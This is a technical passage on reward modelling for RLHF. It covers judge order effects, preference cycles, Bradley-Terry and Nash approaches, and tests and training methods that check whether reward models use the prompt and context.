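When a judge supplies the reward, order effects can make the same response receive a reward in one comparison and a penalty in the next. If the program randomises the order, these updates tend to cancel, leaving noise. If it always puts the new response in the position the judge favours, most new responses win regardless of quality. In the summary experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in 76% of its verdicts when the article was at the top.

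A cycle makes the reward depend on the comparison partner. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then A earns 1 when the program compares it with B and 0 when it compares it with C. If the program instead scores each response by its win rate against the other two, all three score 0.5. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, so all three advantages are zero, and the language model learns nothing from that prompt.

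### Removing order effects

The simplest remedy is to ask in both orders and average:

P(A beats B) = ½ [ P(A wins when first) + P(A wins when second) ]

Position bias can be removed by judging each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities. If A wins with probability 0.8 when first and 0.4 when second, A's average is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, whichever response is listed first. For the typed decision models of Lukassen and colleagues, averaging doubled the computation and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. If a judge returns only a verdict, the pair is a tie whenever swapping the order reverses that verdict. Averaging doesn't remove cycles, because each pair still has its own probability.

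Zarei and colleagues let the judge answer "equal" and had it analyze each summary in writing before comparing the two on four separate criteria. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two presentation orders by 44% to 65%. Adding only the "equal" option, with a single question about overall quality, increased disagreement in six of eight settings, because judges often said "equal" in one order and named a winner in the other.

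The 44% to 65% figures use forced choice on each criterion as the baseline. That baseline was less consistent than the single overall question in seven of the eight settings. Compared with the overall question, the full procedure still did better in seven settings, but for GPT-4o-mini with the article first, disagreement rose from 28% to 36%. The full procedure named a consistent winner on only 9% to 29% of comparisons. Most of the others were ties in both orders, which provide no training signal.

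*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) trains the judge to give consistent verdicts, using labels derived from its own verdicts. The judge reads a question and two responses, writes a critique and picks a winner, eight times for each pair. A verdict counts as +1 if it favours the second response and −1 if it favours the first. The program adds the average of the eight verdicts to the average of the pair's labels from earlier passes over the data, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. For example, if five of the eight verdicts favour the first response, their average is −0.25. If all the earlier labels favoured the second response, their average is +1, so the sum is +0.75 and the second response stays the winner.

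Each verdict receives a reward of +1 for matching the label and −1 for contradicting it. A critique receives another 0.1 if it supports the label and closely resembles the other critiques. The memory of earlier labels contributes most to accuracy. Removing it from an 8-billion-parameter judge lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 73.5% to 70.4%, while removing the critique reward lowered it to 72.2%.

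To measure order effects, Liang and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the judge was right in both orders. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's average score on two benchmarks from 59.9% to 65.2%, compared with 61.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning on human labels. Some of the gain came from better general accuracy, but the judge also reversed itself less often. On RewardBench, its both-orders accuracy was 8.9 points below its ordinary accuracy before training and 6.1 points below afterwards. Ordinary accuracy includes half the pairs on which the judge reverses itself, so these gaps imply that it reversed itself on about 18% of pairs before training and 12% after.

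It is unclear why the method reduces order effects. The repeated verdicts all concern the same order, so a judge that always picked the response shown first would give the same verdict every time and earn the full reward. The reward uses no human labels, but the researchers did use them to discard the pairs that the starting model always judged correctly.

In their work on image generation, Bai and colleagues train on pairs but show the model only one candidate image at a time. For each labelled pair, the model writes eight separate evaluations of each image, each ending in a score. An evaluation of the preferred image earns a reward if its score exceeds the rejected image's mean score by a set margin, and an evaluation of the rejected image earns one if its score is below the preferred image's mean by that margin. Suppose the margin is zero, the preferred image averages 0.70 and the rejected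 one 0.65. A score of 0.68 then earns a reward whichever image it is for, while a score of 0.60 earns one only if it is for the rejected image.

An initial reward based on the Bradley-Terry probability kept rising as the gap between two scores widened, even for pairs already in the right order, and so pushed scores towards the ends of the scale. Under the margin rule, the reward stops rising once the gap is large enough. With about 4,000 pairs, this rule raised accuracy from 53.0% to 58.2% on one image-editing benchmark and from 65.8% to 67.9% on the corresponding image-generation benchmark. The image-generation figures exclude tied pairs. Scoring images separately often produces ties, which neither the swap test nor the triple test would reveal.

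### Removing cycles

Liu and colleagues keep the pairwise judge but delete the verdicts that cause cycles. The judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt, and a fast algorithm searches for a ranking that contradicts few of the verdicts. They drop the contradicting verdicts and score each response by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. The method assumes that a wrong verdict usually conflicts with several correct ones, so a ranking that contradicts few verdicts can exclude the wrong one and keep the others.

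With only a single cycle of three responses, no other comparisons can settle the order, so the procedure has to break a tie. It gives the three indistinguishable responses scores of 1, 0 and −1. Win rates would make all three equal, which better reflects the evidence.

The gains in training were small. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, compared with 52.0 when Elo ratings supplied the reward and 49.1 before training. The first two scores had margins of error of about 1.1. Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair rankings by deleting as few verdicts as possible. Agreement with human rankings rose for one judge, fell for another and stayed the same for two. Each change came from just one of the 28 pairs of systems switching order.

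*ELSPR* (2025) intervenes earlier, by filtering non-transitive preferences out of the judge's training data. It notes that a previous attempt with six different prompt templates brought little improvement.

### A cycle that scores cannot represent

These repairs assume that a cycle is a mistake. Suppose instead that, even with unlimited labels, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model would then need a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 for each pair, or 2.54 in total around the loop. But the model gives each response a single score, so the gaps around any loop must add up to zero, and no Bradley-Terry model can fit these preferences.

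If every pair is equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Now suppose the dataset contains A–B eight times as often as each of the other pairs. At the best fit, the model predicts the correct total number of wins for each response. C wins 70% of its comparisons with A and 30% of its equally many comparisons with B, so its score must lie halfway between theirs. Writing d for the gap between A and B, the condition for A is

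8σ(d) + σ(d/2) = 8 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 5.9

The solution is d = 0.68. The model ranks the responses A, C, B and predicts that A beats C 58% of the time, although A loses to C 70% of the time. Best-of-n sampling would choose A. B would rank first if B–C were the common pair, and C would if C–A were. People's preferences are the same in all three cases, so the top-ranked response depends on which pair was compared most often.

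*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a policy writes both responses in each pair, the best-fitting reward model depends on that policy. The eight-to-one ratio arises here when the policy writes A and B each eight times as often as C. If training then produces a policy that mostly writes A and C, the C–A pair becomes the most common, and a reward model fitted to the new data ranks C first.

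The dependence disappears if some Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly. Otherwise common pairs weigh more in the KL divergence that training minimises.

### General preference models and Nash training

A model can instead learn the probability P(y1 beats y2 | x) directly, without assuming that it comes from two scores. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this probability is the share of people who prefer y1, so how often each pair appears in the data no longer affects it. Munos and colleagues require P(y1 beats y2 | x) and P(y2 beats y1 | x) to add up to 1. A judge that reads both responses meets this condition only if the program averages its results over the two orders.

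*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds the condition into the model. Its General Preference Model turns each response into a list of numbers and computes the log odds from two lists in such a way that swapping them reverses the sign. In the simplest case, each response has two numbers, a and b, and

log odds that y1 beats y2 = a1b2 − b1a2

We can draw each response as an arrow from the origin to the point (a, b). Three arrows of length 0.99, spaced 120 degrees apart, reproduce the 70% cycle. If b is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a1 − a2, which is the Bradley-Terry model. The network still runs only once per response, so this design needs about as little compute as separate scoring.

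In a cycle, every response loses to another, so a preference model alone doesn't determine which response a policy should produce. Munos and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, the game theory term for a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In the 70% cycle, the equilibrium policy produces each response a third of the time. Against that policy, A, B and C each win with probability (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5. The equilibrium doesn't depend on how the developer sampled the pairs.

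The Nash-MD algorithm trains the policy against an opponent that blends the current policy with the starting policy. At each step, it forms the new policy by multiplying the opponent's probability for each response by a factor that grows with that response's win rate against the opponent. With a KL penalty towards the starting policy, there is provably exactly one equilibrium, and the policy's KL divergence from it after T steps is at most a constant divided by T.

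In a summarisation experiment, the language model PaLM 2 Large preferred the best Nash-MD policy to a conventional reward-model baseline 59.8% of the time. With other blends of the two policies, the figure ranged from 28.4% to 56.1%. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't fair because the two approaches used different learned models. The experiment also doesn't show whether cycles contributed to the difference.

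### Whether preferences really cycle

Errors can produce cycles even when the true preferences form a ranking. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and a judge is right 90% of the time on each pair, with independent errors. It will produce a cycle on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of triples. We would therefore expect a fairly accurate judge with no cyclic preferences to produce cycles at rates of a few percent, like those measured for current judges. Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their model of the noise.

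Repeated labels can distinguish random errors from real cycles. If the judge votes three times on each pair and the majority wins, the rate of cycles caused by random error falls from 9% to 2.7%. In the real cycle, where the judge favours each response over the next 70% of the time, the rate at which the cycle appears rises from 37% to 49%. A cycle that appears more often with more labels is not random error, though a constant bias in the judge could still cause it.

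Real cycles can also arise when each person's preferences are transitive. If three equal groups rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The cycle again comes from hidden context, and recording each person's group would separate the data into three rankings without cycles.

Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so across any population of people with stable rankings, the three percentages can add up to at most 200%. The 70% cycle adds up to 210%, so no such population could produce it, even if each person sometimes chose at random in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes. Either individuals have cyclic preferences, or labellers judged the three pairs by different standards. At these percentages, a developer would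 need about 400 labels per pair to put the total 2.5 standard errors above the limit.

Mixed standards easily produce cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as votes on which of two language models was better, and found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 exam subjects. The search covered every combination of three measures, so it shows that cycles are easy to find but not how common they are. Each measure on its own ranks the models without cycles, so specifying one measure in the context would remove them.

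The best evidence for real structure in intransitive choices concerns language models' own preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a weaker property than the Bradley-Terry model requires. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C should be at least the larger of those two win rates. If A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time, the choices break this rule without forming a cycle. The paper found significant violations for every model and dataset tested, including moral dilemmas, and no single ordering with independent noise could explain them. Several orderings predicted the choices better, as one would expect if a model applied different standards to different comparisons.

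No one yet knows how often people's preferences cycle once the context is fixed. All the rates in the table come from language models, though Munos and colleagues say human intransitivity has long been studied. Cycle rates are low for judges with a fixed criterion, so separate scores are a reasonable default. If a cycle persists after repeated labelling in both orders, the developer should first look for a missing criterion or user group, and consider a general preference model only if neither explains the cycle. In the example with three groups, the Nash policy gives each user their favourite response a third of the time, while a reward model that is given the user's group can rank that response first every time.

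## Checking that the model uses the context, and training it to do so

A reward model can pass the tests for order effects and cycles without using the prompt at all. For example, a program that scores responses by length picks the same winner in either order and never produces a cycle. To find out whether a model uses its context, a developer has to change the context while keeping the responses the same.

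### How a model can fit the labels without the prompt

In a typical preference dataset, each response appears under only one prompt. Take any reward model r(x, y), and let s(y) be the score it gives response y under the prompt that y came with. For every labelled pair,

s(y+) − s(y−) = r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)

A model that computes s therefore has the same Bradley-Terry loss on the training data as the original, even though it doesn't use the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out this shortcut. The loss falls whenever the score gap within each pair grows, whether or not the prompt affects it.

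A reward model can predict many labels without the prompt, using the response's length, tone and visible mistakes. The response also often reveals the question, as when an answer begins by listing the subtractive primary colours. These cues also work on held-out data from the same source, so ordinary accuracy may not show that the model ignores the prompt. Training a large network for only one pass prevents it from memorising the responses, because few of them appear twice, but it doesn't remove these cues.

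A reward model that uses only the responses cannot fit the same pair under two prompts with opposite labels. It gives the pair the same score gap g both times, so its total loss is −log σ(g) − log σ(−g), which is lowest at g = 0, where the model is guessing and the loss is 1.386. A model with a gap of +3 under one prompt and −3 under the other has a total loss of only 0.097. Such reversed pairs are useful for testing whether a model uses the prompt and for training it to do so.

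### Swapping the prompt

The simplest test keeps two responses, replaces their prompt and checks whether the gap between their rewards changes. Mao and colleagues tried this on QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, using two of its training datasets. When they substituted prompts drawn at random from the same dataset, the gaps stayed centred near their original values, so the model was mostly scoring the responses independently of the prompt.

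It is unclear how far the gap should move. Two answers about tax are both useless to someone who asked about the sky, so the gap should probably shrink, but one answer may still be more truthful or better written. A random swap can show that the prompt has little influence, but not which comparisons the model gets wrong.

More carefully chosen substitute prompts make the result easier to interpret. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescore responses under random prompts, prompts of similar length, prompts with similar wording or meaning, related prompts that ask for something else, and paraphrases of the original. A paraphrase should hardly change the scores, while a related prompt with a different request should change them.

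They also replaced every prompt with one generic instruction, such as "Please respond." The correlation across prompts between the models' mean scores and the mean human ratings, which had been between 0.40 and 0.58, fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Released reward models therefore do get some useful information from the prompt. However, this correlation measures only how well a model predicts which prompts have better responses on average. A model could use the prompt for that and still ignore it when choosing between two responses.

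### Matching responses to instructions

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test called Contrast Instructions. Each item has two instructions that are similar but not equivalent, and the response that people preferred for each. In one item, the first instruction is about the primary colours in subtractive colour models and the second is about those in additive models. The researchers used an embedding model to pick the instructions from four datasets, which cover question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing.

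The test has two measures. Response consistency is how often the right response outscores the other response under the same instruction. Instruction consistency is how often a response scores higher under its own instruction than under the other instruction. Reward models based on LLaMA-7B averaged 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency, where guessing gives 50%. Three of the researchers, voting on 100 items, reached 82.8% and 81.7%.

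Scores near 50% do not prove that a model ignores the instruction. Suppose it gives these scores:

| | "Cyan, magenta, yellow" | "Red, green, blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Subtractive question | 5 | 4 |
| Additive question | 3 | 2.5 |

The model prefers "cyan, magenta, yellow" under both questions, so its response consistency is 50%. Its instruction consistency is also 50%, because "red, green, blue" scores higher under the subtractive question, where it is the wrong answer. The gap in favour of "cyan, magenta, yellow" does shrink from 1 under the subtractive question to 0.5 under the additive one, which is the right direction, but not enough to reverse the preference.

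Another problem with instruction consistency is that it compares scores across contexts. Adding 1.75 to both scores for the additive question changes no comparison within a context, but it raises instruction consistency from 50% to 100%. Shen and colleagues expected lower results on this measure because training ranks responses, not instructions. The measure is hard to interpret for any model trained only on comparisons within a context, because that training doesn't determine what constant is added to all the scores in each context.

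A safer measure is the change in the gap. For instructions A and B with right responses a and b, it is

[ r(A, a) − r(A, b) ] − [ r(B, a) − r(B, b) ]

Context offsets cancel within each bracket, and any quality that a response has under both instructions cancels between the brackets. In the example, the result is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Developers should report this measure together with response consistency, because a positive value doesn't guarantee the right choice.

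Contrast Instructions mainly tests whether a model can recognise a response that answers a different question. It doesn't test cases in which both responses answer the question and the better one depends on who is asking.

### Reversing the context

Pitis and colleagues built their preference-reversal datasets for those cases, and the pineapple-pizza essays described earlier come from them. GPT-4 Turbo generated more than 20,000 items in pairs, so that each context has an alternative that reverses the preference. The test set has 1,000 paired samples and shares no prompts with the training set. Without the context, a model's accuracy should be no better than chance, about 50%.

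| Model | No context | With criteria | With scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13 billion parameters | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral reward model, 7 billion | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same Mistral model after fine-tuning | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

In a check of 100 samples, human judgements matched the labels 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios. The fine-tuned model was trained on data from the same source, so its accuracy partly reflects familiarity with how GPT-4 Turbo writes contexts. But at least some of what it learned carries over to a different dataset, because fine-tuning also raised its accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7% on Multifaceted Bench, where the context is a system prompt. GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.0% there.

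The no-context column is essential to this kind of test. On Preference Bench, an older dataset that also supplies a criterion with each comparison, the same models scored between 80% and 95% without seeing the criterion. Adding it raised no model's accuracy by more than about two points, so high accuracy on that dataset is almost no evidence that a model uses the context.

Pitis and colleagues also tested two criteria that should override ordinary preferences. One told the model to give random ratings, which should lower agreement with the human labels to 50%. The other asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor responses higher, which should reverse its choices. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, UltraRM agreed with the labels 77.1% of the time with no criterion and 71.9% when told to prefer poor responses. A complete reversal would have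 given 22.9%. Under the same instruction, agreement fell from 72.0% to 39.3% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 77.2% to 51.8% for the fine-tuned Mistral model. Fine-tuning had taught the Mistral model to follow reasonable criteria much better than one that contradicted its usual standard of quality.

For Chatbot Arena, Pitis and colleagues also had GPT-4 guess a context for each comparison. With these contexts, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose by less than one point, to 78.1%. When GPT-4 saw which response the person had chosen before writing the context, accuracy rose to 90.9%, though such a context may partly give away the answer. This fits the earlier error bound, under which a model that compares responses well in a known context can still fail because it has the wrong one.

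User profiles are easier to infer because many choices reflect the same profile. As reported earlier, a profile inferred from 32 labels works nearly as well as the true one. Even a rough profile helps, because the model's default preferences can mostly conflict with a user's. With no profile, the model agreed with two of the five imaginary users only 31.3% and 37.0% of the time. Profiles inferred from eight labels raised both figures to about 67%.

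### What newer models do

These results date from 2024, and every preference in the reversal datasets is synthetic. Later studies use different data, so their figures can't be compared directly with those in the table.

*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can rank responses by a principle stated in ordinary language, such as preferring clear, concise wording without jargon. Its benchmark, RABench, has 1,002 rankings, which give 31,806 pairs. Four language models judged the responses, an algorithm found the rankings most of them agreed on, and two people checked each one. GPT-4.1 ordered 82.5% of pairs correctly, DeepSeek-V3 80.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.8%. Three conventional reward models scored between 63.0% and 71.4%.

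GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the four judges that set the reference rankings, which may have helped them. More importantly, a version of Yu and colleagues' model that was never given the principles still ordered 67.4% of pairs correctly. The conventional reward models' results are therefore close to what a model can achieve by judging general quality alone.

*RLBFF* (2025) introduced PrincipleBench, a smaller benchmark with human labels. It has 487 pairs in which one response satisfies a principle and the other doesn't, and includes only judgements on which all three annotators agreed. Human labels avoid the circularity of testing a language model against rankings by other language models.

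Models are worse at using a context that consists of a user's past choices. In the label-reversal test described earlier, *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) found that only 14% of initially correct predictions changed on average. The models still used the histories to some extent. On one dataset, a 500-million-parameter model reached 97.1% accuracy on its training data with the histories and 48.4% without them. But its accuracy on test data was only 53.3%, even with the histories.

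The paper suggests that such models rely on cues such as which questions a user has asked, rather than which answers the user preferred. This is the same kind of shortcut as judging a response without its prompt. Both models in the study had at most 1 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. However, even strong general-purpose models struggled on the personalised benchmark described earlier.

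*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) predicts from theory that a model given only a user's binary choices can't adapt to users whose preferences differ from those in its training data. Experiments with a simple transformer and a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model supported the prediction, and adding the time each person took to choose fixed the problem. This is compatible with the success of the inferred profiles, because GPT-4 Turbo could describe those imaginary users in words, drawing on what it already knew about people, while the small models had to infer numerical weights from the choices alone.

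### Training on reversed pairs

The most direct remedy is to train on pairs whose label depends on the context. Pitis and colleagues raised the Mistral model's accuracy this way, from 86.7% to 98.5% with criteria and from 74.9% to 96.2% with scenarios.

Shen and colleagues did something similar by training on examples in the format of Contrast Instructions. Response consistency rose from 53.6% to 64.2% and instruction consistency from 49.4% to 62.9%. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed most of the improvement.

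They also tried two methods that don't use this format. One replaces words in the training responses with synonyms, and the other averages a response's score with the scores of very similar training examples. Together these raised the two measures to only 57.3% and 54.1%, which is unsurprising, since neither shows the model the same response under a different instruction.

Reversed pairs can also teach a model a new shortcut. Mao and colleagues took half of a dataset of Reddit preferences and added a copy of each pair with the label reversed. To justify the reversal, they added a sentence to the prompt asking for the longest or shortest response. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the combined data scored 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% for one trained on the original data alone. It had learned to favour responses that people had originally rejected.

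These outcomes probably differ because the contexts were more varied in one dataset than in the other. In Mao and colleagues' data, every reversal concerned length, so the model could fit the added pairs with a simple rule about length. Pitis and colleagues' criteria covered many features, which made it harder for the model to find a rule that worked without understanding the context. A developer should therefore vary the reasons for reversal, and keep some kinds of context out of training to test whether the model can follow kinds it hasn't seen.

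### Separating the part of the gap that ignores the prompt

Collecting reversed pairs is expensive, so Mao and colleagues looked for a way to make better use of ordinary data. They split the reward gap for each pair into two parts:

Δ(x, y1, y2) = Δ_related(x, y1, y2) + Δ_free(y1, y2)

The prompt-free gap Δ_free is the same under every prompt, and the prompt-related gap is whatever remains. Many splits have this form. Mao and colleagues choose the one in which the prompt-related part, averaged over prompts, favours neither response:

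average over x of σ( Δ(x, y1, y2) − Δ_free ) = ½

They show that this split keeps as much information in the prompt-related preference as it can hold without sharing any with the prompt-free preference.

The left side falls steadily as Δ_free rises, so a binary search can find the solution. Suppose a model gives two responses a gap of +10 under one prompt and −1 under each of four others, all with equal weight. If its scores always lie between −6 and 6, Δ_free must lie between −12 and 12. At the midpoint, 0, the average is 0.42, which is below one half, so Δ_free must be negative. At −6 the average is 0.99, so Δ_free lies between −6 and 0. Halving the interval repeatedly leads to −0.49. Subtracting this from each gap gives a prompt-related gap of +10.49 under the first prompt and −0.51 under each of the others.

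The gaps average +1.2, which favours the first response even though it loses under four of the five prompts. Mao and colleagues avoid averaging rewards because one extreme value can dominate the average and scores under different prompts may not share a scale. Averaging probabilities limits the influence of any single prompt.

During training, the program calculates the prompt-free gap for each labelled pair, counting it as positive if it favours the winner. It updates the model on pairs where this gap is small or negative, and puts the others back to be tried again a limited number of times. When the gap is large and positive, the model already favours the winner whatever the prompt, and another update would mostly strengthen that tendency. Updating on a pair with a negative gap instead weakens the model's bias towards the loser.

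In one test, where the longer response won in 80% of the training pairs, selecting pairs in this way raised the average RewardBench score from 50.6% to 55.8%. On the data with reversed length preferences, it raised the score from 46.4% to 51.6%, close to the 52.0% from the original data alone. With 300,000 ordinary pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 72% to 82%. RRM, an earlier method that adds artificial combinations of prompts and responses to the training data, reached 77%.

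The split depends on which prompts count as plausible for a pair of responses, which we can't calculate for most datasets. Mao and colleagues therefore give the original prompt a fixed weight and share the rest among other sampled prompts. If the original prompt had all the weight, the method would classify the whole gap as prompt-free. The method also treats every prompt-free preference as a prejudice, although some are sound. For example, people prefer correct arithmetic under nearly any prompt.

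RewardBench can't show whether the gains came from better use of the prompt, because it doesn't test the same two responses under different prompts. A prompt-swap test before and after training would be better evidence. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) considers RewardBench no longer relevant for comparing the best reward models, partly because they have little room left to improve on it. GPT-4 also determined the right answers to some of RewardBench's difficult chat questions, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

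### Predicting the prompt from the response

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a response which addresses its prompt should contain enough information to reconstruct the prompt's meaning. They collected 20,000 prompts with four responses each and trained a linear decoder to predict an embedding of the prompt from a representation of a response. Responses to the same prompt share its intent but differ in length and style, so the decoder should learn to rely on the shared intent.

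The decoder's squared error, s(x, y), is low when the response fits the prompt. Lu and colleagues add it to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( [ r(x, y+) − r(x, y−) ] + k · [ s(x, y+) − s(x, y−) ] )

where k sets its influence. Suppose the labels alone would lead to a reward gap of 1. If the winner's error is lower and the second term is −0.5, the reward gap has to grow to 1.5 to give the same probability. If the second term is +0.5, the gap shrinks to 0.5. The finished reward model therefore favours responses from which the decoder can recover the prompt, and it doesn't need the decoder when scoring new responses.

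The decoder ranked an original response above a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It ranked the response that people had chosen above the one they had rejected only 48.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the error adds information that the labels don't contain. It also means that the decoder's measure of how well a response fits the prompt does not by itself predict what people prefer.

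RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8% with a 9-billion-parameter model, above RRM's 85.9%. With a 2-billion-parameter model, it rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, below RRM's 75.5%. A more relevant test used two long versions of helpful responses, one of which drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, and the new model preferred it 64.2% of the time. This is direct evidence that the new model uses context better, although it still chose wrongly in more than a third of cases.

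Accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller one. A refusal contains little information about the dangerous request, so the decoder treats it as a poor fit. Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term when the winner's error is much higher than the loser's, but this evidently solves only part of the problem. They also warn that the method may reward responses that are on topic but false. A language model trained on this reward might learn to restate the question, since that would make the prompt easy to recover.

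### Following written principles

Yu and colleagues train a reward model, RewardAnything, to judge responses by a principle given in the input. The model reads the principle, a prompt and several responses, writes out its reasoning, and then scores and ranks the responses. The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 for training and 50 for RABench. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for matching the reference rankings, with a larger penalty for misordering two responses that differ greatly in quality.

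Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RABench from 71.3% to 81.9%, almost level with GPT-4.1. Accuracy fell to 73.9% when the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Ordinary supervised training on the same data lowered the original model's accuracy to 62.3%, which Yu and colleagues attribute to memorisation.

The held-out principles came from the same hand-written collection as the training principles, so RABench tests new principles of familiar kinds. A model can also get credit for pairs that it can order without the principle. A stricter version would include the same responses under opposing principles, such as one that favours detail and one that favours brevity. Because RewardAnything reads all the responses together, a developer would also need to check whether their order affects its judgements.

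### Adapting weights to a user's choices

For contexts made of past choices, *Using Context Is Not Enough* changes the model's weights instead of adding the choices to its input. As the model reads a past comparison, it computes a list of internal activations for the chosen response, k+, and another for the rejected response, k−. It then updates one of its weight matrices:

W_new = W_old + η v (k+ − k−)ᵀ

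where v is a direction associated with higher reward and η is the step size. New responses that resemble the user's chosen ones then score higher, and those that resemble the rejected ones score lower.

In the paper's simplified one-layer model, reversing all the user's labels exactly reverses their effect on a reward gap. Suppose the gap is 0.5 without any history and the user's choices add 0.8, for a total of 1.3. Reversing the labels gives 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the prediction flips. If the choices had added only 0.3, the gap would change from 0.8 to 0.2 and the prediction would stay the same.

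The share of predictions that flipped rose from 14% to 78%. The method is designed to make predictions depend on the direction of the labels, so accuracy on new comparisons is more informative. On one dataset, the 500-million-parameter model reached 75.4%, compared with 53.3% when it read the history as text and 69.6% for the method of *One Adapts to Any*. On another dataset, the gain was smaller, from 60.5% to 64.0%. All the users were simulated, and real people may be less consistent.

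### Whether the trained policy improves

Improving how a reward model uses context matters mainly if it leads to better responses. Three of the studies compared responses produced using an ordinary reward model with those produced using a modified one.

| Study | Use of the reward model | Measure | Ordinary | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Usefulness, rated by people | 50.9% | 57.8% |
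| Mao and colleagues | Best of 32 responses | Win rate, adjusted for length | 35.8% | 44.7% |
| Mao and colleagues | Choosing pairs for DPO | Win rate, adjusted for length | 30.5% | 40.6% |
| Lu and colleagues | Best of 8 responses | Win rate, adjusted for length | 48.3% | 49.9% |

Shen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they measured the change in context use and had people rate the responses. Relevance and factual accuracy hardly changed. The modified reward model was trained on examples in a different format, which may have helped in other ways, and the experiment covered only one 7-billion-parameter model and one source of questions.

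Mao and colleagues report larger gains, but RRM accounts for much of the improvement with DPO, reaching 39.5%. The gain in Lu and colleagues' test is small, and the win rate without the length adjustment didn't change. Lu and colleagues also didn't train a policy, so their test can't show whether one would learn to exploit the decoder's weaknesses.

Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot using RewardAnything and a single written principle about handling dangerous requests. It refused slightly fewer safe requests than the original chatbot, and more of its refusals offered a helpful alternative. A chatbot trained with a conventional reward model did worse on both measures. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the principle, because the two reward models also differed in many other ways.

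These experiments measure general quality or compliance with one fixed standard. They don't test whether a policy changes its answer when the same prompt comes with a different context, though getting it to do so is the main reason to condition a reward model on more than the prompt. To test this, a developer could train two reward models on the same responses, one with reversed contexts and one without, and use each to train a policy. Both policies would then explain why the sky is blue to a six-year-old and to a physics student, and people who know which reader each answer is for would judge the answers.
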